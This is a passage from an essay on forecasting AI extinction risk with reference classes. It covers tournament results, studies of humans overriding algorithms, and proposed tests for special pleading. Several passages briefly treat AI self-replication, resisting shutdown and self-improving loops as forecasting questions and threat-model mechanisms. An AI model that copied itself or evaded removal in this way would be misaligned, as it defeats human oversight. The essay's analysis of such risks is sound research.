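One of taw's commenters suggested that reference classes work because sorting things by visible features usually also sorts them by the hidden features that determine what happens. In *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), Stuart Armstrong compares the process to a statistical regression, which estimates how much each feature of a project, such as its budget or number of staff, adds to the time it takes. On this view, people argue about reference classes because they do not yet know which features matter, and the argument ends once somebody has a good enough model of the causes.

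Armstrong's example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a government rewards schools for higher test scores, schools find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. Because we know why this happens, we also know when it won't, so we don't have to treat the law as a base rate and expect every target to fail. For example, a central bank can target a level of national output without much trouble, because the manager of a single shoe factory has nothing to gain by faking sales to change interest rates.

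Armstrong used the same idea against Hanson's growth modes. He argued that the pattern may be a coincidence, because there are very few modes, someone had to select them, and each seems to have its own local explanation. A commenter disagreed, because farming and industry may both have come from changes in how new ideas spread. Armstrong asked whether a newly discovered trove of documents about the Industrial Revolution would change anyone's view of how farming began. The commenter said that a large enough trove might. If a common cause were found, Hanson's growth modes would become much better evidence about AI.

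No regression is possible for human extinction, because it has never happened, but some animal species have died out while others have survived. Large animals that bred slowly suffered most when people arrived, while rats and pigeons did very well. We breed slowly, like mammoths, but we are numerous and live almost everywhere, like rats. Researchers could use records of thousands of species to find out which of these features protected animals more. They would still have to ask whether that feature would also protect us from a machine, which might not hunt for food or compete for the same land.

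### Do different classes explain the disagreement?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, reports that 169 people took part in four stages. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. The AI experts thought extinction from AI this century was much more likely than the superforecasters did, and months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap.

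Their records since then have not settled who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their 2023 study to find out where the disagreement came from. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered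 their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. One of the best short-term questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

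The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely, while the worried participants started from what humans did to other animals. This matches the split in Freitas-Groff's table, so we can use his figures to estimate how much of the disagreement the choice of class could explain.

Suppose a forecaster mixes the average rate for new species, 6.7%, with the average for known threats, 0.005%. Giving the new-species rate a weight of only 1.7% produces the sceptics' 0.12%. No weight produces the worried group's 20%, because the mix can't exceed 6.7%. If the forecaster replaces the 6.7% with the 50% rate for humans and megafauna, a weight of 40% is enough. A difference in reference class could therefore explain the whole gap, but only if the worried participants also set aside the other apes or had further reasons for concern. The comparison is rough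 in any case, because the study counted a permanent collapse as a catastrophe and its forecasts ran to 2100.

The participants' longer forecasts suggest that speed mattered at least as much. The sceptics gave 30% and the worried participants 40% when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population or widespread misery. A sceptic who just put AI among harmless technologies would hardly say 30%. The groups differed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, only about 2.3% would have fallen before 2100.

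Experts and superforecasters now seem to agree about some of the danger. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, both groups thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. These experts are a broader group than the worried participants of 2023. Such an event could also fall far short of extinction, so a superforecaster can expect one by 2050 and still think extinction very unlikely.

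None of these studies can show whether people's reference classes cause their forecasts or the other way round. The 22 participants in 2023 held firm views before they joined, and may have picked the comparison that suited them, as Yudkowsky suspected people do. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people with no settled opinion to start from either extinct animals or earlier technologies, then give everyone the same arguments and compare their final forecasts. They could also ask committed sceptics and worried experts to weight a list of classes before seeing the base rates, and check how well those weights predict their existing forecasts.

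## When citing a mechanism becomes a way to escape any base rate

Almost every new case has something that the past cases lacked. Suppose a forecaster describes projects by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the manager has done similar work before and whether the team shares an office. If all of the million or so combinations are equally likely, the chance that a new project matches any of 100 past projects on all 20 features is about 1 in 10,000.

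Real projects resemble one another, but a forecaster can still make an exact match unlikely by listing more features. If each of 20 features is present in nine projects out of ten, independently of the others, the chance that a new project exactly matches at least one of 100 past projects is about 37%. With 40 such features, the chance falls to about 2%.

Anyone who keeps looking for differences can show that almost any case is unique, so if uniqueness were enough to rule out a reference class, base rates would almost never apply. Kahneman's curriculum team was unique in this sense, as was every team before it, yet Fox's figures for those earlier teams gave the right forecast.

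Special pleading means claiming that one's own case is exempt from a rule on grounds one would not accept for others. Someone who cites a missing mechanism may be doing this or may have found a real reason to distrust the record, and the two arguments can sound identical.

### The software manager and the first aeroplane

*The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a dialogue about this problem. It reworks the argument in Plato's *Phaedo* that since waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, life must likewise come from death, so souls must survive in the underworld. In Yudkowsky's version, Plato has read the research on the outside view. When an invented opponent called Phaecrinon objects that dying and falling asleep are different, Plato accuses him of reasoning like a software manager who says, "My project is different from yours, because I have better programmers."

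Plato has a point, because the manager will always have a reason to exempt his project from the record of late software. If Phaecrinon can exempt death from the pattern of sleeping and waking, it is hard to see why the manager can't do the same.

Phaecrinon replies that the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew although all earlier flying machines had failed. He adds that very few of the possible arrangements of metal and fuel would land on the Moon. The engineers behind the first landing must have worked out in advance which ones would, and they could not have done so by counting earlier landings.

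Plato replies that engineers assume each screw will behave as it always has, and that their calculations have often worked before. He thinks people should trust the inside view only where the outside view supports doing so. Phaecrinon says Plato is conceding that the outside view has limits, and wants to add another for cases with very different causes. Kahneman's team ran into the same kinds of delay as other textbook teams, but someone who always finishes Christmas shopping a day before Christmas should not expect to finish a textbook a day before the deadline.

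Plato's best argument is that Phaecrinon knows this only with hindsight. A person writing the first textbook in history might have reasoned that shoppers face traffic and crowds, while a writer controls the whole job and should finish even earlier. This reasoning also cites a real difference in causes, but it leads to the wrong answer.

Phaecrinon accepts that it is hard to reason about the causes of something new, but he thinks arguing from surface resemblances is hopeless. Life resembles a candle that burns out at least as much as it resembles a cycle of sleep and waking, and nothing could show which likeness matters more. Two people who disagree about causes can at least argue about the same thing and may eventually test it. Plato replies that they may only be agreeing "on folly", and that either of two conflicting outside views could still be more reliable than the best inside view. Yudkowsky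 ends there, without answering Plato's objection.

The dialogue also gives no way to sort the cases that fall between its clear examples. Calculation works for engineering with well-understood parts, and the past record works for familiar tasks that people are too optimistic about. AI research has some features of both. One commenter suggested dividing the subject into separate questions. How much progress one small team will make towards powerful AI is a question about research projects, which have a long record. The commenter thought the outside view was less suited to the question of how powerful AI can become.

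### Meehl's broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified exemption. A formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema this week. An observer who knows the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, the example is clear because the observer can be almost certain that the leg is broken, and a broken leg is very likely to keep someone at home. Meehl thought that mental health professionals hardly ever had information this good about a patient, so they should hardly ever overrule a sound formula.

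We can calculate how selective an observer has to be. Suppose the man goes to the cinema in 90% of the weeks when his legs are sound and never when one is broken. The formula always predicts that he will go.

1. If the observer overrides the formula because of a real broken leg, a certain error becomes a correct forecast.
2. If the leg is not really broken, the override raises the chance of an error from 10% to 90%, which costs 0.8 of an error on average.
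3. Overriding therefore pays only if more than 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, of the supposed broken legs are real.

Over 100 weeks with one real broken leg, the formula makes about 11 errors. An observer who spots that leg but also imagines nine others makes about 17.

Research comparing people with formulas mostly supports Meehl's caution. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies that had tested both on the same questions about health and behaviour. Grove and Meehl give the number of studies as 136 in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while people were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. People did worse relative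 to formulas when they had interviewed the patient, even though one might expect an interview to reveal exceptions like the broken leg.

These studies compare people's judgement with formulas in general. Records from businesses and courts, unlike the studies, isolate the occasions when someone had a particular reason to depart from a formula.

### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Many companies start with a computer's forecast of next month's sales, which planners then adjust for factors it leaves out, such as a coming promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), planners at the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. Planners at the fourth company,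 a retailer, changed 8% in one product group and 14% in another.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that the manufacturers' planners reduced the average forecast error by only 3.6 percentage points. Large changes helped most, and small ones often made the forecast worse. Planners did much better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised one, and more than a third of their upward changes were in the wrong direction. If they had made only the downward changes, the average error would have fallen by over 20 points.

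Fildes and Goodwin think planners needed courage to make a large change to a forecast, so they made one only when they had reliable news of a particular event. Planners made many of the small changes because they saw causes in random movements. In one example, a planner says sales rose because customers were stocking up before a price increase. Customers had not stocked up before the previous year's increase, which the planner blames on high interest rates. Forecasters at one company ignored all data more than three years old because "back then the trends were different", but there was no evidence that they had ever checked this.

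The retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock would keep the shops from running out, which is more than the shops expect to sell. Judged as sales forecasts, their upward changes seemed terrible, because they doubled the average error from 32% to 65%. An exemption can look absurd simply because the people discussing it have different outcomes in mind, for example when one person is talking about serious harm from AI and another about extinction.

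Later evidence is no more favourable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products.

### Judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the law allows them to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. An algorithm scores this risk and recommends release or detention. The judges departed from its recommendation in 18% of cases. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended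 releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both assess defendants equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 defendants out of 100, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 80 with the lowest risk scores had been released. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved, but the court assigned judges more or less at random, so lenient judges' results gave a good idea of how similar defendants behaved when released.

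The overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest beat it. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by tossing a coin to decide when to override the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they were not simply more restrained. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for the next, unrelated defendants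 fell by as much as about 12 percentage points. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that these explanations are only suggestive, because the study covered 62 judges.

### From overrides to unprecedented events

People who think they have a special reason to ignore a formula, even experienced professionals, are therefore often wrong. This is a good reason to be suspicious when somebody claims an exemption for AI. But it does not show that the old rate is right. The algorithm and the sales software had been shown to work on thousands of similar cases, whereas nobody has been able to test whether the safety of past technologies predicts human survival after a new one.

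Political forecasting is a little more like AI forecasting. Kokotajlo describes Tetlock's 1987 to 2003 tournament, in which simple rules, including extending the latest trend, beat the experts. Kokotajlo adds that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much less so at five, ten or twenty. The evidence against using special reasons to set aside a base rate is therefore weakest for the distant events that people most want to forecast.

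The cases where overrides helped are a better guide. Planners did best when they had reliable news of a specific event that the computer had left out and that would have a large effect on sales. Such information can exist even when the event has no precedent. Meehl's observer doesn't need to have seen this man with a broken leg before, because he knows from other people's broken legs that the man will probably stay home. Similarly, an argument about AI is stronger if people have tested its parts elsewhere, as Hanson asks.

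### Keeping a record too long

Forecasters can also keep using a record after it has stopped applying. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The table gives some of the forecasts, including Todd's own, which predicted faster progress than most.

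| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
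| Solving an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Some of these errors came from trusting an old record. Todd explains that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but early in 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Many of Todd's forecasts therefore fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. But a forecaster could have done better by extending the newest trend, without any theory about a new mechanism. The results are a reason to take a recent change in the record seriously, but they are weaker evidence for any particular explanation of it.

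The mathematics forecast was too low for a different reason. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because finding a new insight might be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers. This was also an argument about mechanisms, because it assumed that new mathematics might need something AI did not yet have.

Todd's results have limits too. When AI in general improves faster than expected, forecasts of test scores, task lengths and revenue all turn out too low together, so five such errors are closer to one independent error than to five. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by 2026, in line with the base rate.

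People who put a new mechanism at the centre of their forecast made the opposite error and predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numbers in the scenario they had helped to write and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, which shows how far the others fell behind actual progress. None of these results concerns human survival, and neither method has been scored on that question.

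### Five tests for special pleading

The failures of planners, judges and software managers suggest five tests for anyone who wants to set aside a base rate:

1. Other people can tell whether a case has the mechanism without knowing which conclusion it supports.
2. The mechanism affects the outcome being forecast.
3. The person who cites it would accept the same exemption if it pointed the other way.
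4. Applied to past technologies, the rule would not have exempted most of them.
5. The person can say what would return the case to the class.

Requiring a definition that doesn't depend on the conclusion rules out reference classes drawn to produce a chosen answer. It also rules out explanations that fit any outcome, such as the planner's account of why customers did or did not stock up. Requiring an effect on the outcome repeats the last of the three questions, and many of the weaker judges' reasons fail it. For example, an out-of-state address is a real difference between defendants, but it does little to predict who will miss court.

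Applying a mechanism to both hopeful and fearful predictions catches people who use it only when it suits them. Suppose someone says the record of harmless technologies doesn't apply to AI because AI will do its own research. A friend then predicts that AI will cure most cancers within ten years, and the same person objects that most new cancer drugs fail. But people did the research behind those drugs, so the mechanism might make that record a poor guide too. To hold both views, the person has to explain why the mechanism matters more for one outcome than for the other. They might point to the years that clinical trials take.

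Suppose a record stops applying to any technology that does something no earlier one did. Perhaps 40 of the 49 harmless technologies did that when they were new. Those 40 form a narrower class with its own record, and none of them caused extinction. Under the Jeffreys prior, the estimate for this class is 0.5/41, or 1.2%, so the exemption raises the forecast only from 1% to 1.2%.

| Past technologies the rule exempts | Estimate for an exempt technology, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
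|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.2% | 0.024% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 17% | 0.33% |
| 0 | 50% | 1% |

A rule for setting aside base rates is almost useless if it exempts almost everything. If it exempts no past technology, the forecaster is left with the starting estimate, which is not evidence of danger.

Someone who exempts a case from a base rate can show that the exemption depends on facts by saying what discovery would end it. The base rate applied to Flint the dachshund again when it turned out that the hospital had merely run out of kennels. If someone exempts AI and can't describe any discovery that would make the base rate apply again, they have made the exemption permanent.

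### Trying the tests on settled cases

Meehl's broken leg is clearly a good reason to set aside a formula's prediction that a man will go to the cinema. A doctor can see that the leg is broken without knowing anything about the cinema, and a broken leg keeps people at home. If the formula had instead predicted that the man would skip a hospital appointment, the observer would accept the same broken leg as a reason to expect him to attend. Few people have a broken leg in any given week, and the exception ends when the leg heals.

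The software manager does much worse. Good programmers work faster, so his reason has some bearing on the outcome. But nearly every manager could say the same, including those whose projects came in late. He would probably not accept weak programmers as a reason to expect a longer delay than usual. And if his last project was late despite his excellent team, he is unlikely to concede that the base rate applies to this one.

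Szilard's argument for the chain reaction also passes these tests. He could describe the process without mentioning bombs, no earlier explosive had used it, and the record of earlier explosives would have applied again if no element had released enough neutrons. But Drexler's argument for assemblers passes almost as well, and nobody has built one. The tests can separate serious claims from excuses, but they can't establish which serious claims are true.

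This is also an easy trial for the tests, because anyone who applies them to these cases already knows how the cases ended. A fairer trial would have people who don't know the results apply the tests to a random sample of old claims. If the claims that passed turned out right no more often than those that failed, the tests would be useless for forecasting.

### What the tests imply about AI

Some people cite AI to justify very broad exemptions from base rates. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* argues that AI tools have made the usual base rates for start-ups and research careers obsolete, so readers should attempt much more. Its mechanism is clear and does affect how fast people can build things. But the essay also says that a start-up can still find no customers and that the chance of total failure stays roughly the same, so by its own argument the base rate for failure still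 holds.

Competitors have the same tools, which could lower the success rate. If three times as many start-ups launch, but customers can support only one and a half times as many, the success rate halves. The rule would also have exempted from the base rate everyone who started a company with the help of personal computers or the internet. A mathematics researcher replied to the essay that AI made them perhaps 1.25 times as productive at most. Todd's results suggest that such figures soon go out of date, so the reply is a poor guide to what AI can do now, but faster research still doesn't create more customers.

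Recursive self-improvement passes the test on past technologies only if it means a loop that needs no human researchers. A wider definition would also exempt lathes and computers from the base rate. People can also check for such a loop without deciding whether it would be dangerous, as METR did when it measured the pace of research at Anthropic.

Critics of the base rate usually say less about what would change their minds. One finding that could do so is that AI did nearly all the research at a leading company, yet each doubling of software ability took longer than the last. An accelerating loop would then no longer be a reason to exclude AI from the base rate for ordinary technologies, though AI might still differ from them in other ways. Critics should also accept that self-improvement could overturn discouraging track records, including the slow progress of AI safety research.

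Copying needs an equally narrow definition. An agent that both plans and copies itself meets the test on past technologies, because ordinary software and worms do not do both, and the definition need not mention disaster. People who cite this mechanism can also name a result that would count against them, such as realistic trials in which each agent made fewer than one lasting copy on average. If they count attackers' copies, they must also include defenders'.

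### Sceptics who reject every mechanism

A sceptic may object that people always claim their case is different. Rejecting every such claim is often a wise rule for everyday planning, because if most of the claims are false, someone who follows the rule will usually be right. But that person will be wrong whenever a record really does stop applying. In 1945, they would still have trusted the record of chemical explosives to predict the power of an atomic bomb.

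The same tests apply to sceptics who class AI with harmless technologies. If a sceptic would reclassify it only after a disaster that killed everyone, no evidence could change their mind in time. A reasonable sceptic can name a less final development that would change their mind, such as AI research that keeps accelerating without people, or an agent that survives determined attempts to remove it.

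Few sceptics reject every argument from a missing mechanism. Those who dismiss the comparison with mammoths because people design AI are making such an argument themselves. It may well be a good one, but by making it they accept that a new causal process can disqualify a record, so they have to judge self-improvement by the same standard. If they rejected all such arguments, they would have to keep the mammoth comparison in their forecast.

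Classifying AI as a technology also needs a reason that bears on survival. Plato called life and death a "cyclical process" and then expected them to behave like other things with that name. The sceptic relies on a name in the same way unless they can say what kept earlier technologies from killing everyone and why that still works. One plausible answer is that people control when to use a machine, but critics dispute this.

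### The regress

Even careful tests can't prevent an endless argument. If most claims about missing mechanisms have been wrong, a sceptic can treat them as a reference class and conclude that the claim about AI is probably wrong too. A critic can reply that this claim is different, because none of the others concerned a machine that improves itself. The sceptic can then answer that the people who made the earlier claims also thought theirs were different. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Plato argues much as the sceptic does, treating each of Phaecrinon's reasons for an exemption as one more excuse.

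The critic's reply overlooks that the class now contains claims, and the outcome is whether a claim turns out to be right. To take a claim out of that class, the critic needs something that makes claims more likely to be right. Self-improvement may set AI apart from steam engines, but it doesn't make people's arguments about AI more reliable. A measurement could do so. By the spring of 1939, the claim about chain reactions was more reliable than most claims of its kind because physicists had counted the neutrons.

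The sceptic has a difficulty as well, because nobody knows how often such claims are right. A forecaster can only guess the rate and allow for doubt about it. Suppose the guess is 10%, and there is a 20% chance that the claim about AI belongs to a better group of claims, half of which are right. The chance that it is right is then

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%.

Someone may question the 20% in turn. Changing it to 15% or 25% moves the forecast to 16% or 20%. If further doubts about those figures are smaller still, they move the forecast less, and it settles. This happens only because each exemption is partial. If every new argument completely cancelled the one before, the forecast would keep jumping between 10% and 50%.

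The 18% is a starting point that evidence about AI itself can change. A forecaster might find evidence that is five times as likely if the claim is right as if it is wrong. The odds would then rise from 18:82 to 90:82, a probability of about 52%. A poor record for such claims means that the next one needs better evidence, but it does not rule the claim out.

Plato's last reply is harder to answer with arithmetic. Two people who argue about causes may agree and still be less accurate than someone who used a crude reference class. The only way to find out is for both kinds of forecaster to write down what they expect over the next year or two and then compare the results, as Todd and *AI 2027* have begun to do. A forecaster who expects self-improvement can predict how fast AI research will speed up, and one who expects business as usual can predict that it won't. Their scores would show who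 understands AI research better, though someone could be right about the pace of research and still be wrong about whether people will survive it.
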